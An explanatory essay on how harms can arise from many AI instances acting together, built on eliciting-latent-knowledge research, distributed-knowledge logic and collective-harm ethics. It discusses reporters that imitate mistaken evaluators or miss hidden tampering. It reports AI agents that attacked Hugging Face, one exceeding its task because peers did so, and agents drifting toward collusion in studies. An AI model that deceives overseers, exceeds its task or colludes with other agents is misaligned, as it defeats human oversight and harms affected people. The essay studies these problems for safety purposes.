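# Population-level effects of many AI instances that no single model represents

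## Models, instances and the idea of eliciting what a model knows

Population-level effects of AI are outcomes that depend on what many running copies of AI systems do together. Share prices can drop because thousands of trading programs sell within the same minute. A job applicant can be rejected by every employer in a city because they all screen with the same software. These effects matter to AI safety researchers because one of their plans for keeping powerful AI under control is to get each system to report honestly what it knows. An honest report from one copy may contain nothing about an effect that exists only across all the copies.

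A *model* is a trained AI system, identified by its weights, the numbers set during training. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own conversation or task. If two people open a chat with the same model at the same time, they get two instances with identical weights, and neither instance has access to the other's conversation. A *population* is all the instances that act in the same period, whether they run one model or several.

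Populations of AI instances are now very large. At a press briefing on 2 December 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). This figure gives the order of magnitude, but the number of users differs from the number of instances because one person may open thirty conversations in a week, ChatGPT does not serve everyone the same model, and only some of those conversations run at any given moment.

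Models now run as agents as well as in chats. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) describes agents as more autonomous systems that can carry out tasks over an extended period without human supervision. OpenAI now sells personal agents, called dots, on its $20-a-month plan; they are always on and act without a prompt. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many agents could run at once from projected shipments of the memory that AI chips need. The chips produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. These figures estimate capacity rather than use, and Li and Bye warn that delays in building data centres could hold that capacity back.

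### The vault and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021), written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is the best-known statement of the plan to make AI systems report what they know. *Latent knowledge* is what a model has worked out internally, whether or not its output includes it, and eliciting it means getting the model to report it. *ARC's first technical report* describes this problem as "central to alignment", that is, to making AI systems do what people want.

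*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the toy case of a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and actuators for a human to operate well, so an AI operates it. The core of this AI is a predictor. It takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, another model learns to predict their judgments, and a search picks actions whose predicted footage scores well.

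The search scores plans only by the footage, so it gives high scores both to plans that keep the diamond on its pedestal and to plans in which somebody swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible but are not satisfied with it, because a clever enough plan may defeat any given set of sensors, and because continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it is an unstable arrangement.

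The predictor is a better source of information than another camera. If it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond *because* a robber will tamper with the camera, then the tampering must figure somewhere in its computation. So Christiano and colleagues propose attaching a second output to the predictor, called the *reporter*. It reuses all of the predictor's computation about what is happening and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

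The reporter is hard to train because people can only grade its answers in situations they understand. The natural approach is to train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that its honesty carries over to hard ones. But two quite different reporters get a perfect score on the easy cases.

Christiano and colleagues call one of them the *direct translator*. It converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. Suppose the predictor tracks what occupies every position in space, while a person thinks only in terms of "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond among the positions and gives the matching human answer, which is what the person should believe. The other, the *human simulator*, ignores the predictor's information about the diamond and uses only the footage and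 the actions to compute what a person who saw them would conclude.

The two reporters give the same answer on every case that people can judge correctly, so the training score cannot separate them. They differ on tampering that no human could spot, which the reporter was meant to reveal. In those cases, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the human graders make mistakes in training, the human simulator scores higher than the other reporter because it copies those mistakes.

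Most of the 2021 document is a game in which one player proposes a repair and the other looks for a case that breaks it. One repair has a human operator stage tricks that fool other humans and then label the data. A reporter trained this way could still do the best possible reasoning with human concepts and miss an attack that rests on physics no human knows. Another repair uses AI assistants to teach humans that physics, but training may find some kinds of knowledge far more efficiently than anything resembling science can explain them. No repair in the document survives the worst case, though it presents several as worth pursuing, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%.

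Christiano and colleagues do not formally define what it means for a predictor to "know" about the tampering, but they describe how to recognise a clear case. The question must concern something definite in the outside world. The fact must matter to the task on which the model trained, so that getting it wrong would lower the model's score. And some feature of the model's computation must track the fact, which must be part of why the model does well. The vault example clearly meets these conditions, because the predictor cannot predict the footage correctly without accounting for the tampering. If a fact makes no difference to how well the model does its task, there is no such reason to expect its computation to track that fact.

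### Why a solution looked like most of the answer

In the abstract of a talk at Harvard and MIT, which Gerlach posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano wrote that eliciting a model's latent knowledge "would go much of the way towards safely deploying powerful AI". He added that this would hold even if elicitation worked only in easy cases, where hardly anyone would dispute what the model knows and the knowledge is simple to explain to a person.

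An appendix to the 2021 document argues for this, though it sounds like too much to get from a question-answering tool. It treats keeping humanity safe as similar to keeping the diamond safe. People need an AI to tell them whether the humans in the footage are really there, whether they are the same people as yesterday, and whether anyone is manipulating their neurons, but not what a good future is. As long as people can get plain facts like these, they can leave the hard questions to their wiser future selves. Christiano and colleagues sketch how a decision might go. A person judges only what happens to them over the next 24 hours and uses that to choose whom they would trust to decide next, and that person then does the same.

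They also describe the alternative, in which AI systems make many important decisions and understand critical facts about the consequences but do not tell anyone. In their example, AIs are building a factory in Tanzania, and humans cannot tell whether it is for making nanodrones meant to kill them.

In that example, as in the vault, some AI system understands the dangerous fact, and the only difficulty is getting the system to reveal it. *Per-model elicitation*, meaning any form of oversight that gets a single model or instance to report its latent knowledge honestly, depends on the same assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a vault, but it is much less obvious that any one system understands the dangerous fact when the danger is spread across a hundred million conversations.

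### Answers held back, and a limit on training for honesty

Is there really a difference between what models have worked out and what they say? For simple facts, yes, and one can measure it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, in *Inside-Out*, a study from 2025, put 1,700 questions to three small open models, about such things as who wrote a book or which company made a product. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and then asked how well different scoring methods rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, with $\Omega$ the set of pairs of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$, and a scoring method $S$, their measure of knowledge is

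$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

which is just the share of pairs that the method puts in the right order. They computed it with scores from the outside (how probable the model makes each answer, or how likely it is to label the answer as true) and with a score from the inside, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states.

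The inside score did better on all three models, by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Meta's Llama to 57% for Google's Gemma. On 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 tries. Some of this may be due to the classifier, which learned from labelled answers to other questions. The gap looks like a limit in how models generate text, and nothing in the results suggests concealment. But they do show that asking a model a question, even 1,000 times, can fail to elicit knowledge it has.

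Whether training can close the gap for certain is a question that now has a partial mathematical answer, and it is negative. In June 2026 Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, rebuilt the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show how facts about the world, an agent's decisions and its reward depend on one another. This let them separate two things that are easy to run together. An answer is *truthful* if it is true. It is *honest* if it is the agent's own best guess, so that $y$ is an honest answer to a question about $Y$ when

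$$\Pr_{M^A}(Y=y \mid \text{what the agent observes}) \;\ge\; \Pr_{M^A}(Y=\hat y \mid \text{what the agent observes})$$

for every other possible value $\hat y$, where $M^A$ is the agent's own model of the world.

An AI can be trained to tell correct computer code from faulty code using a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn either to predict whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say, because both policies score perfectly in training. The two policies give opposite answers on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that no training that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback in training is perfect. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent ends up imitating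 the evaluator.

The theorem about perfect feedback assumes that the evaluator errs somewhere outside the training cases, which is hard to dispute. It also assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables. This makes the developers' task easier, since it removes the problem of translating between two pictures of the world. Finally, it assumes that the training process is *indifferent* between agents that do equally well in training, so it might return any of them.

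I would look hardest at indifference, if one wanted a way out.

Real training favours some reporters over others, and much of the 2021 document is about how to make it favour the direct translator, for instance by preferring reporters that need less computation. Friedl and colleagues note that feedback could also come from methods that read a model's internals, not just from its behaviour, and the classifier in *Inside-Out* is a crude tool of that kind. So the proof rules out a guarantee from one family of methods, but it does not show that honest models are impossible, or even unlikely.

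### Suppose every instance were honest

Suppose some mix of training and internal inspection solves the problem of eliciting what a model knows, so that every instance of every model answers every question with its own best guess and holds nothing back.

A *population-level effect* is an outcome that depends on what many instances do together and not on any one of them alone. For example, suppose a hundred thousand people in one country ask the same travel assistant on a Friday in July for a quiet beach within two hours' drive. A hundred thousand instances recommend the same small cove, which has room for about three hundred people, and by Saturday noon the cove is crowded and the road is blocked for miles. Removing any single recommendation would not change the traffic jam.

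If one of the instances is asked on Friday whether the cove is quiet, it will say yes, because the reviews agree that it is. If asked whether the cove will be quiet tomorrow, it will also say yes, because that is the most probable answer given one conversation and a pile of old reviews. The second answer is honest but false. Friedl and colleagues give a similar example from football, in which a referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and makes an honest but wrong call when they make a mistake. In their analysis, honesty leads to true answers only when the agent is capable enough and its observations are enough to single out the right answer. Better elicitation does not add to what an instance has observed. It can draw out a harmful fact that one instance knows, but the fact may be available only from the pooled knowledge of many instances, or not even from that.

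The instances at the beach never communicated with each other, but the hundreds of OpenAI agents that attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 formed teams and divided up the work. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, they also called themselves a "collective" or a "swarm". A participant could therefore have known about the joint action, and an honest one could have reported it.

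## Why no instance holds the facts about the whole

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes the reasoning of one agent in the Hugging Face attack. The agent recognised that breaking into outside systems went beyond its task, but carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". The harmful fact was in that agent's own reasoning, so it was *held by one*, like the tampering in the vault, which the predictor had to track.

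A harmful fact is *held jointly* when no single instance knows it but it follows from their combined knowledge, and *held by none* when it does not follow even from that.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, to analyze networks of computers in which each machine sees only its own memory and the messages it receives. Under its definition, a group has *distributed knowledge* of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know that fact. If one member knows that it is raining, and another knows that the match is off whenever it rains, the two have distributed knowledge that the match is off, even if they never speak.

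Halpern and Moses write $D_G\varphi$ when the group $G$ has distributed knowledge of a fact $\varphi$, and $S_G\varphi$ when some member knows it. These form a ladder, since whatever a member knows is also distributed knowledge, and whatever is distributed knowledge is true:

$$S_G\varphi \;\Rightarrow\; D_G\varphi \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi$$

A fact $\varphi$ is held by one if $S_G\varphi$ is true, meaning at least one instance in the group $G$ knows it. It is held jointly if $D_G\varphi$ is true but $S_G\varphi$ is not, meaning the instances could work it out by combining what they know, but none knows it alone. It is held by none if $\varphi$ is true but $D_G\varphi$ is not, meaning the instances could not work it out even by combining what they know.

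### A dock that takes two lorries an hour

A warehouse's loading dock can unload two lorries an hour. Three haulage firms each use an AI instance to arrange deliveries, and on Monday each instance emails the warehouse to book a lorry in for ten o'clock on Tuesday. Nobody reads the inbox until the next morning. Each instance has read the dock's limit on the warehouse's website but can see only its own booking. If someone asks on Monday whether the dock will be overbooked, each honestly answers that it has no reason to think so, but three lorries arrive on Tuesday.

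*Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) sets out the standard way to check who knew what, which is to list the situations that an agent cannot tell apart from the real one. The agent knows a fact if it is true in all of them. If 1 stands for a firm that booked ten o'clock and 0 for a firm that did not, the real situation is 111. The first firm's instance sees only its own booking, so it cannot rule out 100, 101, 110 or 111. The dock is overfull only in 111, so the instance does not know that the dock is overfull. The other two instances are in the same position.

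For the group, one keeps only the situations that none of the three can rule out:

$$\{100,101,110,111\}\cap\{010,011,110,111\}\cap\{001,011,101,111\}=\{111\}$$

Pooling what the three instances know leaves only the real situation possible. The dock is overfull in that situation, so the instances have distributed knowledge of the problem. Further bookings by telephone would not change this, since more lorries only make the queue longer. But the instances could never establish from their pooled knowledge that the dock had room, because a caller might have taken the last place. If one of the three bookings had come by telephone instead of from an instance, the instances could not have discovered the problem by pooling what they knew, although anyone who looked through the warehouse's records would have found it.

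Halpern and Moses use the term *fact discovery* for the step from distributed knowledge to knowledge that some individual has. Their example is a deadlock, in which several programs wait for one another in a circle and none has information about the whole circle. A detection algorithm combines information from the separate machines until one of them has enough to identify the deadlock. An overseer could do the same for the dock by collecting the three e-mails.

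What an overseer can learn about the whole depends on whether it collects the instances' opinions or records of what they did. Halpern and Moses stipulate that agents can know only true things, but an honest answer, as Friedl and colleagues define it, is only a best guess. All three instances would tell the overseer that the dock will be fine, while their bookings together would reveal the queue. Likewise, a hundred thousand honest predictions of a quiet beach would make the overseer very confident of something false, while a hundred thousand records of "I recommended this cove" are good evidence of a traffic jam.

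Researchers also disagree about what counts as pooling, and Galimullin and Kuijer compare two main definitions. Under the more common one, which the calculation above uses, members may share the information they hold between them in any way, even by merging their neural networks. Under the other, they can share only what they can express in sentences of a given formal language. Anything that is distributed knowledge under the second definition is also distributed knowledge under the first, but the reverse isn't always true. An overseer who reads written reports learns at most what instances can put into words. This is enough for lorry bookings, but it may be too little for something like a slight shift in the tone of advice.

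Even if the instances could talk to each other, they could not always learn everything the group has distributed knowledge of. *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (2016) treats the belief that they could as a misconception. For example, the group can have distributed knowledge that "the dock is overfull and the first instance does not know it", but the first instance can never know this, because learning that the dock is overfull makes the second half false. On one reading the paper gives, distributed knowledge is better understood as the knowledge of a third party outside the group who has access to what every member knows.

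That third party may be hostile. Großmann cites work by Glukhov and colleagues showing that individually safe responses can be combined to reveal harmful information. He also describes a small hacking group stuck on a target with unfamiliar software. Suppose the group asked one instance to explain the architecture, another to interpret some logs and another to adapt some code. Each request could be permissible on its own, and only the group would have all three answers.

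### What the pool leaves open

*Group knowledge and individual introspection* (2023) describes distributed knowledge as what a "wise man" would know if he had complete knowledge of what each member of the group knows, and treats this as the upper limit on what the group can know. An overseer who relies only on reports from instances has the same limit, even if the reports are honest. The overseer will usually know less than the wise man, because the wise man also draws every conclusion that follows from what he knows.

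Someone who read all three e-mails on Monday night would know that the dock would be overfull at ten, but not whether the third driver would go home or wait in the road and block the fire station. Nor would they know what the hauliers would do afterwards. If the hauliers decided that the dock was unreliable and started booking two slots for every lorry, then a month later the warehouse would be turning firms away while its bays stood empty half the morning. No instance held any part of this fact on Monday, because it depended on decisions that people had not yet made.

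If ten thousand instances each advise a household to sell the same share, pooling their reports would show how many recommendations they made, but not how far the price will drop. That depends on how many households follow the advice, who is willing to buy, and what those buyers do when they see the price start to move. A model or a person who knows a lot about how markets usually react can forecast the drop, but the forecast could be wrong.

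Großmann's example of such a reaction is predictive policing, which Ensign and colleagues studied in 2018. Police find more crime where they patrol more, the software learns from what they find, and it sends more police to the same place. Ensign and colleagues showed that this loop can run away even if police observe crime at its true rate in each area they visit. The records would therefore mislead as a whole even if each one were accurate, because earlier decisions determined which records exist.

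Some facts may not exist yet when someone asks about them. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same work becomes useful to someone who wants to do harm. No one could have elicited this fact when the system gave its help, because it did not exist yet. In the telephone booking example, the fact did exist, and someone could have found it by looking outside the instances. No instance holds either kind of fact, but only the second kind can be measured.

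### Answering "no" and meaning it

An overseer might instead ask each instance whether its own action causes harm. At the dock, every instance would say no. With three lorries booked, they would all be wrong, because the dock can take two and removing any one booking would have prevented the queue.

If a fourth firm books the same slot, removing any single booking still leaves three lorries for two places, so no single booking is responsible for the dock being overfull, even though the queue is longer than before. If the overseer asks each instance whether the dock would have had enough places without its lorry, each can honestly answer no, and this time the answer is also true. Parfit (1984) discusses the same structure in *Reasons and Persons*, where he calls it *overdetermination* and uses the example of altruists who bring more pints of water than a cart can hold.

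In Parfit's best-known case of this kind, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and no single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end the pain is severe. Parfit calls this the Bad Old Days. He then imagines the Harmless Torturers, each of whom presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand victims' instruments. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

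In Parfit's Harmless Torturers case, each of a thousand torturers can truthfully say that nobody can tell whether he pressed his button, yet together they cause severe pain. Parfit concludes that each still makes the pain worse, because a pain can become better or worse by an amount too small to notice. He supports this with an example of a thousand wounded men who share water from a cart. One extra pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. If an unnoticeable improvement were no improvement, then no step from 100 pints to 1,000 would help anyone, and a man would be no better off with a whole pint than with a tenth of one, which Parfit considers absurd. So a torturer who counts his own effect as zero is mistaken, and these small effects add up to all the pain the victims suffer.

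Parfit argues that people who deny that pain can be imperceptible can still condemn the torturers for what they do together. His principle for such cases requires each member of the group to know the facts, including that the group's acts together cause suffering, and to believe that enough of the others will act. The torturers meet this condition, but an instance that recommends a beach or books a lorry does not, so its act is not wrong under this principle.

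### Adding up small chances

There is a well-known reply to all this, and it is a good one. Suppose that harm comes in lumps, so that every 1,000th action of some kind sets off 1,000 units of harm and the other 999 actions do nothing. An instance that has no idea where its action falls in the sequence has one chance in 1,000 of setting off the harm:

$$\frac{1}{1000}\times 1000 = 1$$

The instance should still say that its action will almost certainly do nothing. But the action's expected harm is one unit, the same as if each action did one unit of harm by itself. If the action brings less than one unit of benefit, the instance should not take it.

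In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) uses this reasoning to defend consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. In his example, a butcher reorders chickens in crates of 25. Of every 25 customers, 24 have no effect on how many chickens a farm raises and slaughters, but the 25th causes an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know which one he is has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected effect of his purchase is that one chicken suffers. Kagan imagines a light that flashes when the next purchase will trigger the order. Real shops have no such light, and the dock had no equivalent signal.

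When a shop orders chickens by the crate, a larger crate makes each purchase less likely to trigger a new order but makes that order proportionally more harmful. The expected harm of one purchase is therefore the same whether a crate holds 25 chickens or 10,000. This reasoning is very attractive for AI oversight because it seems to let an instance estimate its share of a group effect without knowing the size of the group.

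Kagan separates these *triggering* cases from cases of *imperceptible difference*, where every act changes something slightly but no act has any chance of making a perceptible difference. He grants that the simple sum therefore comes to zero and that these cases need a more complicated argument. In the end he holds that a single act might trigger the harm in every case of collective harm.

The philosopher Julia Nefsky attacked that step in a 2011 reply to Kagan. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post defending consequentialism, quotes two of her examples. In the first, a village overfishes its lake, and Kagan looks for the one fish too many. Nefsky suggests that there may be no such fish, because there may be no sharp boundary between a stock that can replenish itself and one that cannot. In the second, somebody turns up a machine a nanovolt at a time, but its display registers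 only whole kilovolts. Close to one kilovolt, a mechanical or environmental fluctuation could change the display at any moment, so one cannot say that it would have stayed at zero without the last nanovolt.

The 2013 post answers that only the word "healthy" is vague. The stock's ability to recover declines gradually, and each fish taken, or every few fish, reduces it a little. With the machine, if the fluctuations are held fixed, there must be some level at which the display changes but would not change one nanovolt lower. Some increment made the difference, though perhaps an earlier one. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, judges that Nefsky found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but did not show that his conclusion was wrong. I doubt that vagueness matters much for lorries, loans and share orders, which come in whole numbers. It is more of a worry for moods and opinions.

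Small harms to many people are easy to add up if you know how many people are affected. Parfit describes a commuter who drives when he could take the bus and delays a thousand other people by two seconds each. The delays total more than half an hour, which may well be more time than he saved, but he can work this out only if he knows how many people he delays.

### What the sum needs

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, raises a more troublesome objection for AI instances, arguing that the expected effect of one act need not be anywhere near the average effect of all such acts. In his example, Richard sells paper T-shirts online. He prints 20,000 at the start of each month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gives the rest to a neighbour to burn. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time. One sale could in principle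 trigger the printing of 5,000 more shirts, but sales never get that high, so a customer who knows all this should expect to have practically no effect on how many shirts Richard prints.

One can put a number on this. With a single trigger, the expected harm of an action is

$$\Pr(\text{exactly } T-1 \text{ others act})\times h$$

where $T$ is the number of actions that sets off the harm and $h$ is the size of the harm. Suppose that Richard's monthly sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500. Then the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt is about one in 80 billion. Multiplied by 5,000 extra shirts, this comes to 0.00000006 of a shirt, where the cancelling argument would give about one. Kagan's shortcut works when a person's uncertainty about what others will do spreads evenly across many triggers. It fails when the person has good reason to think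 that the nearest trigger is far away. Nefsky drew on Budolfson's argument in a later survey, as *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) recounts.

Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, thinks that Budolfson makes too much of the stocks and waste in a supply chain. They move the triggers further apart without removing them, and a rarer trigger usually sets off something larger. Small changes in demand may also have effects in later years, for instance if a slightly worse return persuades a rancher to give up cattle. But Hedden concedes that nobody can prove from first principles that the expected harm is large enough, because the probabilities depend on the evidence a person has. He also notes that the more someone learns about where the triggers are and what others will do, the smaller the expected effect of their own act usually becomes, except in the rare case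 where they learn that their act is right at a trigger.

Giving every instance complete information can make the total harm harder for an overseer to estimate. Suppose 1,000 instances each take one action, and one of those actions will cause 1,000 units of harm while the rest cause none. If every instance knows this, 999 of them can truthfully report that their action does no harm, and an overseer who samples ten instances will most likely get ten such reports. If no instance knows which action is harmful, each reports an expected harm of one unit, which gives the overseer a better picture of the total.

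To do the calculation properly, an instance needs to know where the triggers are, how much harm each one causes, and how many others are likely to act, with some idea of how uncertain that number is. General knowledge of economics helps with the triggers and the harm, but the number of others depends on what is happening outside the conversation.

### Whether a capable instance could work it out

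A sufficiently capable model might infer that it is one of many, since it has presumably read that popular models run in huge numbers of copies. When a user asks for a quiet beach on a Friday in July, an instance could reason that thousands of others are asking, that its copies will give them the same answer, and that the cove it recommends is small. An honest instance would then tell the user that its advice is likely to cause a traffic jam.

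I think this objection is partly right, and Halpern and Moses's account of knowledge shows which part. In their account, an agent's knowledge depends only on the information it started with and the events it has observed since. An instance starts with its weights and any standing instructions, and it observes whatever appears in its own conversation or task. The weights can contain information about how prices react to a wave of selling, the general fact that models run in many copies, and the model's own habits. Habits are especially useful because an instance can estimate what its copies will tell other people by considering what it is about to tell the person it is talking to.

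The weights cannot contain facts that arose after training ended. They cannot include how many copies of the model are running this morning, what users have asked those copies, what instructions different businesses have given them, or what another company's models are doing at the same time. An agent with web access can look up some of this, such as last month's user numbers or a report of a traffic jam, but not the other instances' conversations.

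Shared weights do not give any instance the facts about the whole. Halpern and Moses note that if a set of processors base their knowledge on one common memory, the differences between what one knows, what all know and what they know jointly disappear. The weights are like a common memory, but one that was complete before any instance started, so the instances gain nothing by pooling what they know from the weights. The only information they could usefully pool is in their separate conversations.

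Reasoning ability cannot make up for a missing observation. Halpern and Moses discuss an old puzzle that illustrates this. Several children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the others' foreheads but not its own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy. If two are muddy, both say no the first time. Each then realises that the other would have said yes on seeing only clean foreheads, so both say yes the second time. With $k$ muddy children it takes $k$ rounds. But if the father leaves out his opening remark, the muddy children never work it out, however often he asks, even though with two or more muddy children everyone could already see that the remark was true. The puzzle stipulates that the children are perceptive, intelligent and truthful, so making them cleverer would change nothing.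 The father has to make the announcement publicly, because telling each child privately would not help.

An instance is worse placed than the children, as it neither sees the other foreheads nor hears the other answers.

Suppose 40 firms use the dock, and a capable instance tries to estimate the risk of choosing ten o'clock. If each of the other 39 firms has a 5% chance of wanting that slot, the chance that at least two of them do is 59%, and the instance should warn its user. If each has a 1% chance, the chance that at least two do is only 6%, and ten o'clock is a sensible choice. The right answer depends on how many firms want the slot, which the instance doesn't know.

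Even an accurate 6% estimate does not tell the overseer which morning will go wrong. The instance sees only its own booking and an inbox with no replies, on a quiet Tuesday and a bad one alike, so it gives the same 6% on both. The estimate is useful for planning because it shows how often to expect trouble, but it cannot be used to detect a bad morning. A capable instance can do much better when the harm is regular. If the cove fills up every sunny Friday, a good guess is right nearly every time. Experiments in which models reason about the group bear on whether they make such guesses at all.

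If every instance guesses that ten o'clock will be busy and books the eleven o'clock slot instead, all the lorries arrive at eleven. Copies of one model are especially prone to this because they are likely to reason the same way and stop at the same point. They could choose slots at random, but to spread the lorries well they would still need a rough idea of how many there are.

### Aligned parts and the whole

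In November 2026 Großmann extended the point from knowledge to behaviour, arguing that alignment "does not compose", meaning that AI systems that each do what people want can still form a group that does not. He reasons that if a single model's alignment is supposed to justify deploying it, that alignment has to hold when the model interacts with other aligned systems. If developers need a separate notion of group alignment, the original guarantee has not carried over. The same problem recurs when the group interacts with people, institutions and changing incentives, so someone has to establish alignment again at every level.

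De Marzo and colleagues count an agent as aligned when it follows its own default opinion, and they found that pressure to conform can drive a whole population to the opposite opinion. Shen and colleagues built organisations out of models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic sets for its Claude models. These organisations were better than single agents at reaching business goals but did worse on ethical criteria. Nakamura and colleagues found that agents with a shared cooperative goal drifted into conflicting goals when they could talk in private, though talk of collusion did not always lead to collusion. Bajaj and colleagues got substantially different group decisions by changing only the order in which agents interacted, while keeping the models and prompts the same.

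Großmann acknowledges that these studies use different notions of alignment and that none of them shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The groups may therefore have gone wrong because their members were already slightly misaligned. The agents in these experiments mostly influence one another, so we can learn little from the results about instances that never have any contact, like those that recommended the cove.

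Großmann also considers other replies. One is to train agents to avoid side effects, for example by preserving the ability to carry out future tasks, as Krakovna and colleagues have proposed. He accepts that this can work in controlled settings but thinks it is much harder in an open society. Another is that people and institutions will soften the effects of AI, as they have with other technologies. He answers that institutions also adapt to new capabilities and incentives, and can create new risks in doing so. A third is that alignment is only meant to prevent catastrophes. He objects that this assumes people can identify the catastrophic risks in advance.

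I think the expected-harm sum gives a better reply. "Does not generally compose" leaves room for cases in which alignment does compose. Where triggers come at regular intervals and every instance counts its expected share of the harm, the shares add up to the total, so instances that each act well will also act well together. The instances at the dock had sound values but lacked one number, the count of lorries already booked for ten o'clock. If the warehouse's inbox had automatically replied with that count, the third instance would have seen that the slot was full and booked eleven, though no automatic reply could have shown it how the hauliers would behave a month later.

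## How alike the choices of copies are

The dock was overcrowded because three instances booked the same hour. If they had spread their bookings over the day, nobody would have queued. The harm from many small acts often depends on how closely the choices coincide, and copies of one model can make very similar choices.

For *Vibe Password Generation*, published in February 2026, security researchers at Irregular typed "Please generate a password" into 50 separate conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They got only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times. At that rate, two people who each ask once have about a 13% chance of both getting that password (0.36 × 0.36).

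The password looks fine to the person who receives it, with 16 characters that include capitals, small letters, digits and symbols. Password strength is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. Standard strength calculators rated a password of this kind at about 100 bits. Irregular used the patterns in all 50 passwords to estimate the real figure at about 27 bits, weak enough for an ordinary computer to crack the password in seconds.

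Even an honest instance could not have reported the repetition, because it saw only one conversation and one strong-looking password. It could have known from its training that language models are bad at producing random text, and recommended a password manager. In Irregular's tests, models did not reliably apply this knowledge. Google's Gemini 3 Pro warned users not to use its password, but only because the password had passed through servers. OpenAI's coding agent Codex sometimes made up a password without using any tool and reasoned that it was a "strong random password".

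GitGuardian, a company that monitors public code for leaked passwords, extended the test to 40 models from 11 companies, with 200 passwords from each. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest share of unique passwords, at 35%. OpenAI's GPT-5 models never repeated a whole password, but 52% of GPT-5.2's passwords contained "7!". One four-character string appeared in passwords from four companies' models.

GitGuardian then looked for such passwords in real code. It classified 28,000 of 34 million passwords from the code-sharing site GitHub (less than 0.1%) as made by AI, and concluded that the problem is not widespread. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords*, expects the problem to matter more as agents start opening accounts by themselves.

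### What copies share and what separates them

A language model writes text one short piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies with the same weights, given the same text, compute practically the same probabilities, so their choices differ only because of the random draw.

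A setting called *temperature* controls how random a model's choices are. Irregular ran its main test at 0.7, a common value. At 0, where the software nearly always takes the most probable piece of text, all ten attempts gave the favourite password. At 1, the highest value Anthropic allows, the favourite still came up twice in ten attempts. Kim, Garg and colleagues, whose own study appears below, describe a similar finding for computer code by Wu and colleagues (2024). They report that a model's programs varied less than the programs it had learned from, and that neither changing the temperature nor using different prompts fixed this.

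Copies also make different choices because they receive different inputs. With the prompt "Please generate a password", Anthropic's coding agent usually ran a proper random-number tool. When the researchers changed "generate" to "suggest", it made up the password itself. People word their requests differently, which makes the answers more varied, but copies asked to "suggest" a password still share the tendency to make one up.

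Copies can also agree because they read the same things. The hundred thousand instances that recommended the cove had all read the same reviews, and a different company's model with the same reviews might well have recommended it too. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, a study of AI trading agents, put these causes into one formula. They first set aside the part of an agent's choice that responds correctly to the facts, such as buying a share because it is too cheap. They split the variance of what remains into three parts: $H$, which comes from habits that all agents of one model family share, $C$, which comes from circumstances that the whole population shares, and $I$, which is particular to one agent. The correlation between two agents is then

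$$\rho_{\text{same family}}=\frac{H+C}{H+C+I},\qquad \rho_{\text{different families}}=\frac{C}{H+C+I}$$

Suppose that 20% of the variance in choices comes from the model's habits, 10% from shared circumstances and 70% from chance and individual context. The choices of two copies of one model then have a correlation of 0.3, and those of two different models have a correlation of 0.1. Switching to many different models would lower the correlation only to 0.1, because the models would still share circumstances such as the news they read.

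### A million instances that count as ten

A correlation of 0.1 sounds like near-independence, and between two people it would be. In a large population it has a surprisingly big effect.

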